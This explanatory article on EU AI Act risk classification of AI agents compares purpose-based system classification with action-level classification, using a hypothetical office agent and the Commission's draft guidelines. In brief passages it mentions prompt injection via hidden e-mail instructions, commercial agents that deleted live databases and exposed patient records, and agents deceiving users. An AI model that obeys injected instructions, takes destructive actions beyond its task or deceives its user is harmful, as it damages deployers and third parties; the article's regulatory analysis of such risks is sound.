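# Action-level and system-level risk classification in the regulation of AI agents

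## AI agents, their tools and the two ways of classifying their risk

A law that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) by risk needs a rule for sorting AI into classes, because the class determines which duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses system-level classification. It gives each AI system a single class, based mainly on the purpose its maker intends, such as marking exams or scoring loan applicants. This works best for software that does one job, but AI agents often do many. The same agent may book meetings and pay suppliers, and the damage it could cause depends a good deal on which mailboxes, databases and bank accounts it can reach. Action-level classification would instead give a risk class to each tool or action, so that duties follow from what an agent can do or is about to do.

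### How an agent acts

EU law does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer for companies, notes that people use the term inconsistently and for different kinds of software. The term usually means an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, with limited human involvement. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, break this definition into five traits: planning, calling outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing things in the outside world, and adjusting the plan based on results. They consider tool calling the main difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

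A tool is software that an agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as an e-mail account, a database or a payment service. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in and produces text and cannot send an e-mail or move money by itself. In *How tool use works*, part of its developer documentation, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, explains that the developer specifies which operations are available and what form their inputs take, and that the model determines when to call them but "never runs anything on its own."

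Suppose an employee asks an office agent to pay the cleaning company's bill. The software around the model passes on the request, together with a list of available tools and the inputs each one needs. The model outputs a short structured message that names the payment tool and fills in the payee's account, the amount and the invoice number. No money moves until the surrounding software has checked whether the agent may make this payment. If it may, the payment service transfers the money and the software returns a confirmation to the model as text. The model then produces the next step, which might be filing the invoice or a question to the employee about why the account number differs from last month's. These steps repeat until the task is finished or a person has to step in.

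An action is one use of a tool, with its particular inputs and effects. Paying €180 to the cleaning company and paying €9,000 to an unknown account are two different actions with the same tool. A permission is an agent's technical right to use a tool, often with limits on data, amount or time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes products in which a user can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. For example, a user can let an agent read the calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

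Ideally, a system outside the model checks permissions, because a model can make mistakes and an attacker can mislead it, for instance by hiding instructions in an e-mail that the agent reads (a prompt injection). If the payment service enforces a payment limit, it rejects any payment above that limit, whatever the model proposes. This makes permissions attractive to regulate. However, the protection depends on the settings, and a payment to a fraudster still goes through if it is within the limit.

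*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes an agent's action space, the set of things it can do, from its autonomy. Tools determine the action space, while autonomy depends on how the agent is configured. A coding agent that asks before every command may have the same tools as one that works through a long task unattended. Stein cites agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to tools that allowed irreversible actions. On this account, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether misbehaviour turns into harmful action. This seems right for the deleted databases, but it is less complete for harm that passes through a person, as when a manager acts on an agent's bad advice. Stein accepts that an agent with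 no tools for acting can still deceive its user.

In the same study, Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein measured use by download counts, which show what developers installed, not what agents then did with the tools. Most of the increase came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do with one of those.

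### An office agent in four configurations

In a hypothetical example, a software company builds an office agent on a separate developer's model and sells the agent under its own name to a retailer. The retailer's staff use the agent in four configurations, which share the same model but have different tools and permissions.

| Configuration | What the agent may do | What it can change directly |
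|---|---|---|
| A | Read calendars and documents | Nothing: it returns text to staff |
| B | As A, and send e-mail and pay invoices of up to €10,000 each | Correspondence with outsiders; the retailer's bank balance |
| C | As A, and read applicant files and rank candidates | Nothing: it returns a ranking to the recruiter |
| D | As A, and use administrator rights on the retailer's servers | Accounts, software and data on those servers |

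Staff use A to find an hour when six people are free or to look up the notice period in a supplier's contract. B can also write to the supplier about a late delivery and pay the bill. Neither action is easy to undo once the message has arrived and the money has been sent.

Like A, C cannot change anything directly. It reads CVs, cover letters and interview notes for a sales job and gives the recruiter a ranked list of applicants. It cannot send a rejection or edit a file, so it affects applicants only through the recruiter who reads the list.

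D mostly does routine work, such as restarting a stalled backup, but its access rights go far beyond what that work requires. It can erase the database behind the web shop. Since administrators can normally grant access to themselves and others, D may also be able to reach payroll or the applicant files, even though nobody gave it a tool for either. A list of D's tools is therefore a less complete guide to what it can do than such a list is for A, B or C.

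The four configurations don't determine how independently the agent works. In any of them, the retailer could require a click of approval for every step or for none.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its stated aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sets out four levels of risk for systems. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level is for high-risk systems, which either are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as software for robot-assisted surgery, or serve uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the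 system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The third level carries transparency duties, under which people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and generated content must be marked. All other systems are at the lowest level, for which the Act has almost no requirements.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many systems, fall outside this scale and have their own chapter. The office agent therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the system around it, as Nannini and colleagues point out for agents built on another company's model.

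Duties depend on role as well as risk class. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. In the example, the software company is the provider of the agent, the retailer is its deployer, and the model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. If the retailer had built the agent for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a weakness in this allocation. Model developers usually have the most expertise and money, while the companies further down the supply chain know what the agent is connected to and what it is for, so each needs information that the other holds.

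The Act has no separate category for agents. Nannini and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, since the legislature wanted to regulate AI systems rather than particular designs that might soon become outdated. The Commission considers the existing definitions of system and model sufficient to cover agents, though it describes its thinking as preliminary. The term "Agentic AI" entered the law through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added a list of codes that testing bodies use to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess, and the list includes agentic AI under emerging technologies. The code defines what an assessor may assess but does not put an agent into a risk class.

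The same amendment changed the dates on which the rules apply. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, except the newest, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028.

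According to the amendment's recitals, the reasons were that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise those companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

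At the end of 2026, the high-risk requirements bind nobody, so the argument about whether they suit agents could still lead lawmakers to adjust them before companies have to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This transitional rule may matter a great deal for agents. If an agent gains new tools every few weeks, whether the requirements cover it will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

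### Three choices for a regulator

The contrast between system-level and action-level classification conflates three choices that a regulator can make separately: what to classify, which criterion to use, and when to classify.

The object being classified can be a model, a system, a tool or an action. Classifying only the model would put all four configurations of the office agent in the same class, since they share the same model. Classifying the system can distinguish them if the law treats the configurations as different systems or at least takes into account how each is set up. Classifying the tool would give the payment service the same class in every agent that uses it. Only classifying the action can separate the €180 payment from the €9,000 one.

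The criteria usually proposed are purpose, effect and autonomy. Purpose and effect can vary independently. Opening a personnel file has the same technical effect whether the agent is looking up a phone number or helping to decide whom to dismiss, so a rule based only on effects would treat the two cases alike. A rule based only on stated purpose would group looking up a meeting with tidying a server, since both are "office assistance", even though tidying a server can destroy the payroll records.

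Autonomy is also distinct from risk. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 individual tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A law that became stricter as autonomy rose would regulate the reminders more strictly than the retrieval of medical records. The scores are a model's estimates, made for one call at a time, and some of the calls may have been simulations. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but it is hard to doubt that autonomy and risk can differ.

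The remaining choice is when to classify risk, and the AI Act does most of this early. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the legislature and the Commission assess risk in the abstract when they define the levels and the criteria, and leave part of the concrete assessment to the provider or deployer. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but for most systems nobody calculates either figure afresh, because the legislature has already judged the risk of whole categories of use.

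Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this way of regulating depends on systems having clear boundaries when they go into use and a fairly stable risk afterwards, and that agents make both conditions harder to meet. A model's developer cannot foresee every danger that will arise when the model is connected to a particular company's tools, so in their view risk has to be managed while the agent runs. Much more is known at that stage, such as the amount and the payee when the payment request arrives. But there is little time to consider these facts, so someone must already have decided which requests to stop.

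In its present form, the AI Act mostly classifies systems by their purpose before release. Proposals for action-level rules mostly classify tools or actions by their effects, either when someone grants a permission or when an agent calls a tool. These choices can be combined in other ways. The Act itself regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities rather than their purpose, and a regulator could classify a whole system by the most dangerous tool it has, or a single action by the purpose it serves.

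This matters for judging criticism of the Act, because a critic can reject purpose as the criterion for classification without rejecting the system as the object classified. Nannini and colleagues, for instance, work within the Act's classes but still hold that a provider's first task is to list everything its agent does to the outside world, all the data it moves, every system it connects to and everyone it affects.

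## How the AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose

Article 6 of the AI Act determines which systems are high-risk, and a provider can apply it by asking five questions. Is the product an AI system? Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one? Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If so, does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply? Does the system profile people, which would rule out the exemption? None of the answers depends directly on the tools the system has. The test does not apply to practices that the Act bans.

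Most of the detail on how to answer these questions comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission released the draft on 19 May 2026 after missing an initial February deadline, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

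According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by a seller of compliance software, the Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There is no sign that it had done so by early December. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), an official account of an 18 November meeting with member states, does not mention the guidelines. Uuk's list of developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published six days later, includes a draft template for a different duty but no final guidelines. The Commission's reading of Article 6 could therefore still change.

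### AI systems and regulated products

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. All four configurations of the office agent meet this definition, since the language model infers from a request what to write or which tool to call. An ordinary script that deletes old backups every night infers nothing, so it falls outside the Act even if it has the same administrator rights as configuration D.

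Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if two conditions hold. First, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. These laws cover machinery, lifts and medical devices, among other things. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules before sale.

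The Commission interprets the requirement for an outside check broadly. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its briefing *Artificial intelligence* (2026), expects this to bring in substantially more systems. According to Secure Privacy's summary of the firm's analysis, a product can meet the requirement if it faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", even if the manufacturer is allowed to check it by following harmonised standards.

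Under Article 6(1), effects matter more than the phrase "intended purpose" suggests. One example in the draft, which Secure Privacy takes from a lawyer's commentary, is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is high-risk because a fault could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, even if the manufacturer advertises it as a way to save gas. So the Act already contains a test based on what happens when the software fails rather than on how it is marketed, though only for physical products.

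The duties for such products may become lighter. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the amended Act requires the Commission to specify which of these systems will have limited requirements. The Commission must do this in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it by a law. The office agent is not a component of a machine or a lift, so this change does not affect it, and its class depends on Annex III.

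### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under the annex only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed, so working in one of these areas is not enough. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. It gives the example of an accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering, which does not count as a law enforcement use because the firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations, not on behalf of the police.

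According to Secure Privacy's reading of the draft, a system that produces a student's final grade is high-risk, but one that gives feedback on practice exercises is not, even though the two might use almost identical software.

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions the provider specifies. The evidence for this intention is the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, and an advertisement counts just as the manual does. How the provider privately hopes customers will use the system is irrelevant. Most of what the system could do is also irrelevant, provided the description is clear and narrow. The European Commission therefore wants providers to describe a system's functions and uses unambiguously, and to describe each context separately if there are several.

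The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose the software company sells configuration A only for finding appointments and looking up information in documents, but a recruiter pastes in thirty CVs and asks for the best five. This misuse is foreseeable, but it does not change A's class, because misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

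Under the Act, only providers of systems already classified as high-risk must consider foreseeable misuse when they manage risks. The software company must therefore consider how recruiters might misuse C, but has no such duty for A. Two rules narrow this gap. If a provider markets a system for almost any use, high-risk uses may count as intended. A customer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can also become responsible for the provider's duties.

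The provider has to assess the intended purpose before it puts the system on the market or into service. In the European Commission's reading, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Early assessment is practical because a high-risk system needs logs, documentation and ways for a person to intervene, which are much easier to build in from the start than to add later. It also lets the company that designed the system make one assessment, when otherwise every customer might have to make its own.

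The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, considers the provider's central role the core of the guidelines. This role gives the provider considerable influence over its own duties, because the same company writes the product description and draws the legal conclusion from it.

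Human involvement does not change the class either. According to the European Commission, the "only relevant determinant" under Article 6(2) is whether the intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, and a person who approves the system's output does not alter what the system is for. A provider cannot take recruitment software out of the high-risk class by adding an approval button, and the retailer's agent stays in the same class however often the retailer requires approval. Human oversight is a requirement that software must meet once it is classed as high-risk. The human's role affects classification only as evidence that the system's own task is small enough for an exemption.

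### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt a system even if its purpose is on the list. Some software is used in an important decision without influencing the outcome, for instance to convert application forms into a standard format. The Act sets out four grounds for exemption, and a system needs to meet only one. The examples in this table come from the European Commission's draft.

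| Ground for exemption | What may qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking applications, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors and contradictions in it | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in completed checks of benefit claims | Proposing outcomes for current cases |
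| Preparing an assessment | Showing an official which legal provisions are relevant | Recommending a decision in a particular case |

The Commission reads Article 6(3) as asking providers to check whether a system meets one of the four grounds, not to weigh its risk case by case, although the article refers to systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A provider may treat a system that meets one of the grounds as low enough in risk even though some risks remain, but cannot use other evidence of safety to make up for meeting none of them. The Commission also wants providers to interpret the grounds narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

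A system that profiles people does not qualify for any exemption. The term "profiling" comes from EU data protection law and means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, performance at work or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement.

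The person profiled can be someone other than the person the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system compares a company's hiring decisions with its earlier ones to find inconsistencies. That task could qualify for exemption, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews. Because this is profiling, the system remains high-risk.

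Secure Privacy explains that a provider whose system qualifies for an exemption must still document its reasoning before release, give it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. These duties apply only to systems whose purpose is on the Annex III list, so a provider whose product matches no listed use does not have to register it, however much damage the product could do.

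### The office agent under the test

To apply the test, assume that the software company sells the four configurations as separate products, and that all the materials for each product state a clear and narrow purpose.

| Configuration | Stated purpose | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find appointments and information in documents | No | Matches no listed use |
| B | Write to suppliers and pay their invoices | No | Matches no listed use |
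| C | Rank job applicants | Yes | Recruitment, Annex III point 4(a) |
| D | Maintain the retailer's servers | No | A shop's servers are not critical infrastructure |

C falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not apply, because a ranking is a value judgement. The exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply either, because C evaluates individual applicants. The other two exemptions require a person to have already completed an assessment, but here the recruiter reads the ranking before assessing the applicants. Even if an exemption did apply, C would still be high-risk because it profiles applicants, using personal data to estimate how well each would do the job. The recruiter's power to make the final decision does not change this classification.

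Suppose the company had instead sold C for filing applications by vacancy and arranging interviews. According to Secure Privacy, the draft leaves such functions outside the high-risk class as long as they do not affect the substance of the decision. C could have the same access to applicant files in both cases, so an inspector could not distinguish them by looking only at its permissions.

B can lose the retailer €10,000 with a single payment and more if it repeats the mistake. But Annex III does not include paying bills or writing to suppliers. The closest entry concerns the creditworthiness of individuals, which B does not assess. A transparency duty towards the supplier's staff may still apply.

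D needs a closer look because Annex III mentions critical digital infrastructure. That entry covers safety components used in managing and operating facilities on which many others depend, such as internet exchange points and data centres. It does not cover the servers behind one retailer's web shop. If the company sold D to the operator of a large data centre, D's classification would depend on whether it had a safety function there.

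So A and C are in different classes, although neither can change anything directly. B and D can do serious direct damage, but they are in the same class as the calendar assistant. From December 2027, the high-risk requirements will bind the provider of C but not the provider of D. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply to what D does.

### The case for classifying by purpose

C also illustrates the best argument for the Act's method. An unfair ranking can deprive someone of a job even if the agent sends no messages and changes no files, and the applicant sees only the rejection. In its overview of the Act, the European Commission says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular result, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or in a claim for public benefits hard to detect. A €9,000 payment to the wrong account, by contrast, appears on a bank statement.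 Under a rule based only on what an agent can change directly, C would be in the same class as A, and its classification would not reflect this harm.

Looking at a system's purpose also shows why human involvement is a weak reason to relax the rules. A recruiter given a ranked list of four hundred applications will probably read the top ones carefully and the rest quickly, if at all. The system has then largely determined who gets a serious chance, even though the recruiter makes every decision.

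Classifying systems by intended purpose also provides legal certainty. A provider can compare its planned product with Annex III before writing any code, and estimate what compliance will cost. The classification has the same effect in every member state, as the European Commission notes, so a company does not need 27 assessments. An authority can begin checking the classification by reading the manual and sales materials, without running the system. If the class depended on a new estimate of the probability and severity of harm for each product, two careful assessors could easily disagree about the same one.

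The method is also largely neutral between technologies. A statistical model from 2015 and a current agent are in the same class if both rank applicants, so a provider cannot change the classification by switching from one to the other. For the same reason, the Act could cover agents without a new category for them. This neutrality applies only to systems that meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which is why the Act covers D but not the nightly backup script.

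In practice, classification is less certain than this suggests. Secure Privacy cites a law firm's count that the part of the draft on Annex III alone runs to 148 pages, about twenty of them on the exemptions. It also cites another firm, DLA Piper, on how hard it is to tell when a supporting tool materially influences a decision, especially if the tool works at a large scale or filters cases early. Ranking is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether the same is true of the many tools that do something between ranking and filing.

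Horion, the lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, expects companies and authorities to resolve the remaining ambiguities through dialogue and a growing catalogue of examples. This may well be sensible, but a company that has to ask an authority how its system is classified lacks the certainty a list is supposed to provide, and examples added later can change a classification that seemed settled.

### Ebers's criticism of fixed categories

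In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Martin Ebers agrees that risk-based regulation is the right approach but argues that important parts of the AI Act do not follow it. Ebers objects, among other things, that the legislature fixed the categories of high-risk uses in advance, so the Act regulates some systems more strictly than their risk justifies and others not strictly enough.

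The AI Act may under-regulate some systems. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, which many people need to get to work. The European Commission also considers a bank that uses an AI system to assess a company's owner as backing for a company loan. This system falls outside the entry on creditworthiness because the loan mainly benefits the company, although a wrong assessment could still cause the owner to lose the business.

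Among the office agents, D is a better example of under-regulation than B. A mistaken payment by B mainly hurts the retailer, which chose to give the agent access to its account and can lower the limit. The high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's money. If D erases the payroll records or exposes the applicant files, it harms employees and applicants who had no say in its permissions. The Act treats D as less risky than C mainly because server maintenance isn't described as making decisions about people.

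Over-regulation is harder to show. The exemptions remove some harmless systems, and the remaining ones mostly affect individuals in ways that matter to them. Someone unfairly rejected for a summer job at a small shop has a real grievance, even if the system ranked only five people. A possible example of over-regulation is a system that reads applications for a warehouse job and removes anyone without the legally required forklift licence. A person could check its results in minutes, but it would probably still be high-risk because it filters out applicants rather than just sorting their papers. On the Commission's reading, the provider could not avoid this classification by proving that the system makes almost no mistakes.

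Ebers believes the Act can still be implemented in a more risk-based way. The draft guidelines do little towards this, since they rule out a separate risk assessment alongside the four grounds for exemption. The Commission has chosen predictability over precision, which is defensible because assessing every system individually would be expensive for small providers and would give every provider more room to argue that its own product is safe. The Commission can add uses to Annex III under certain conditions, although that is slower than changing an agent's permissions.

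The criticism applies more strongly to agents than to the software the legislature mostly had in mind. If a program does one job, its purpose is a good guide to the harm it can do. A program for marking exams, for example, can do little harm beyond marking them wrongly. D's purpose is to maintain servers, which gives very little indication that it can also reach the payroll. Because purpose is a weaker guide to risk for agents, a list of purposes will misclassify more systems.

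However, Ebers objects to categories fixed in advance, and these need not be based on purpose. A fixed list of dangerous tools would have a similar defect. If the law put every payment tool in a strict class, that class would include an agent that may spend €20 a month on stamps but not the agent that ranks job applicants.

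## Agents without a fixed purpose and tasks split among several agents

An agent is easy to classify if its provider sells it for one clear, narrow purpose, but many companies sell agents without naming a particular use, for example as "an assistant for all your office work". A customer may ask such an assistant to summarize a lease in the morning and shortlist job applicants in the afternoon, so someone has to decide what its purpose is. If several agents share the work of shortlisting, someone also has to decide whether to classify them separately or together.

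### Whether the provider or the user sets the purpose

Companies regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people could use them for tasks listed in Annex III, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The law firm argues that because the user decides what to do with such a tool, the user also defines its "intended purpose" in the regulatory sense, and may take on a provider's duties if that purpose is high-risk.

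Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), under which the provider's intention determines a system's intended purpose. The user's choice does not change what the first provider intended, but it can have a legal effect under Article 25. A customer who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider, and may then be responsible for that purpose.

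In practice, the dispute is mostly about who has to do the compliance work and when. If the purpose emerges only through use, the developer of an assistant meant for any task has no high-risk duties when it sells the product. Each customer who uses it to rank job applicants must provide logs and technical documentation for software that somebody else wrote, which a small shop is unlikely to manage. If the developer's broad description already counts as a purpose, the developer has to prepare the assistant for marking exams and scoring loan applicants, even though most customers only want help with their e-mail.

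Gardhouse and colleagues consider the question unsettled under the Act itself. A provider might be able to avoid the high-risk class by describing an agent's use as outside Annex III, or authorities might be allowed to examine how people actually use the agent. They welcome the Commission's draft guidelines as a much-needed clarification. The Commission determines an agent's purpose from what the provider has written, but it considers all of the provider's materials together and counts an unlimited purpose against the provider.

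### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

An authority applying the rule for general-purpose systems in paragraph 12 of the draft would start with the provider's instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation. Article 3(12) does not name contracts, terms of service or usage policies, so the European Commission has in effect added them to the relevant evidence.

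The authority would then check whether these documents present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If they do, it would look for consistent limits on the system's purpose or a consistent exclusion of high-risk uses. If it finds neither, the Commission treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, so the system is high-risk even if the provider has never mentioned recruitment or any other use on the list.

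A provider cannot avoid this result just by adding a disclaimer. In the Commission's view, terms of service that prohibit high-risk uses do not help if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote those uses. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent in all the materials.

DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar. Many providers advertise their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which relate to areas in Annex III. To avoid the presumption, these providers would have to rewrite their advertisements as well as their terms of service. Unusually, a provider can rebut the presumption only with its own documents. Paragraph 12 contains no exception for a provider whose usage records show that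 no customer has ever used the system to rank an applicant.

Whether the Act supports this presumption depends on how much a general description specifies. On an ordinary reading, a company that advertises an assistant for "any task" has included ranking applicants, so the Commission's interpretation is close to the text of Article 3(12). The interpretation is less convincing when a company calls its product a general-purpose assistant and gives no examples, because the Commission then infers that the provider intended a use from its failure to exclude it. The guidelines are not binding, so such a provider could ask a court to reject the inference.

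### The same agent under different descriptions

The following table shows how paragraph 12 would probably apply to configuration A, the read-only office agent, if the software company changed only how it describes the product.

| How the company describes A | Probable class |
|---|---|
| An assistant for any task in the office, with no limits stated | High-risk |
| The same, with a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service and a video of a recruiter shortlisting applicants | High-risk |
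| A general office assistant; all materials exclude the Annex III uses and specifically mention ranking applicants | Probably not high-risk |
| An assistant for finding appointments and information in documents; all materials agree | Not high-risk |

Agent A has the same model, tools and permissions in every row. A recruiter who pastes in CVs could get the same shortlist from each version.

The third row is the least certain. The Commission accepts either a limited application or an exclusion of high-risk uses, so a provider should be able to keep a broad product and exclude the uses on the list. But the draft gives no example of wording that would be concrete enough. An exclusion of "all uses in Annex III of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689" is precise for a lawyer, but a shop manager would learn almost nothing from it about which uses are excluded.

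Configurations B and D would also become high-risk if the company sold them as assistants for any task because, as with A, someone could use them to rank applicants or for another listed purpose. B's payments and D's administrator rights would not affect the classification. Oddly, A, which cannot change any files, is high-risk when the company sells it as an assistant for any task, but D is not high-risk when the company sells it for maintaining servers.

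Most providers will presumably write the exclusions, since doing so costs far less than meeting the high-risk requirements. Exclusions help somewhat, because they warn the customer and let an authority hold a company to its terms of service when its advertising contradicts them. But paragraph 12 concerns descriptions and does not require the provider to make the agent refuse an excluded request. An exclusion can also leave the customer with less help. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the amended Act normally requires a provider to assist a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one, but not if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system this way.

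### Where capabilities count

In paragraph 12, the European Commission says that its presumption applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given the system's functionalities and capabilities. The words "in particular" suggest that feasibility marks the clearest cases and is not a strict condition. Feasibility could still matter to some providers, such as a company that advertises a transcription program for use "in every department". If the program can only turn speech into text, ranking applicants is not a feasible use of it.

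This consideration barely distinguishes between agents built on large language models, because nearly all of them can read a CV and compare it with a job description without a special tool. Direct access to applicant files makes an agent's use in recruitment more foreseeable, but users can also supply the files by hand to an agent that lacks such access.

Capabilities also count only towards uses already on the Annex III list. D's most dangerous permission, deleting a database, is irrelevant here because it does not make exam marking or credit scoring more feasible. Under the draft, capabilities also do not override limits that the provider has described clearly and consistently.

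Gardhouse and colleagues summarise this last point slightly differently from the Commission. They say a bare disclaimer fails where the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, while the Commission says it fails where the provider's presentation provides for or promotes those uses. The difference could decide how A is classified, because ranking applicants with A is feasible whatever the company's brochure says, but a carefully written brochure would not promote that use.

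### Several agents working on one task

A company might also try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a listed use into smaller jobs for separate agents. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The exemptions for minor tasks, such as sorting applications by grade, then do not apply to the individual parts. The Commission explicitly extends this to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

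Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case. A function falls outside the high-risk rules altogether if it is separable, goes into service independently and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The provider must document and register an exempt system, but not one that falls outside the rules.

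Paragraph 90 makes this harder to apply. It denies the exemptions to a system that contributes to a combined influence on a decision, "or" that is part of complex interconnected systems such as agentic ones. Read literally, the second condition removes the exemptions from every component of an agentic system, even one that only converts file formats, which would contradict paragraph 76. The Commission probably meant to repeat paragraph 75, especially since paragraph 90 refers to paragraph 72, which concerns the evaluation of natural persons, not linked systems. The final version needs to correct this, because a provider of small components for agents could otherwise find support in the guidelines both for and against an exemption.

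### A recruitment task divided among three agents

Suppose the retailer receives four hundred applications for a sales job. It links three smaller agents, each passing its output to the next, instead of using configuration C, which would rank the applications.

| Agent | Task | Considered alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Copies qualifications and work history from each CV into a standard table | May be exempt as a narrow procedural task |
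| Matching | Marks which of the recruiter's criteria each applicant meets | Probably high-risk, because it evaluates individuals |
| Invitation | Offers interview times to the ten applicants with the most marks | May look like ordinary scheduling |

None of the three agents produces a ranking, but together they decide which ten people get an interview, and under paragraph 75 they are one high-risk system. The combined system also profiles applicants, which rules out every exemption regardless of how the retailer divides the work.

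The intake agent shows why it makes sense to assess the agents together. Converting a CV into a table is close to the standard example of a harmless procedural task, but an error in the table can affect who is selected. If the intake agent misreads a foreign diploma and leaves the field empty, the matching agent finds one criterion unmet and the applicant drops below tenth place. Because the evaluation uses the table, the intake agent does not meet the condition in paragraph 76.

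The result changes if the retailer connects the agents differently. If the recruiter chooses the ten candidates and the invitation agent only finds a time that suits everyone, that agent no longer affects who gets an interview. It is then probably separable, particularly if the retailer also uses it to arrange meetings with suppliers. If the retailer removes the matching agent and the recruiter reads the original CVs, using the table as an index, the intake agent may regain its exemption.

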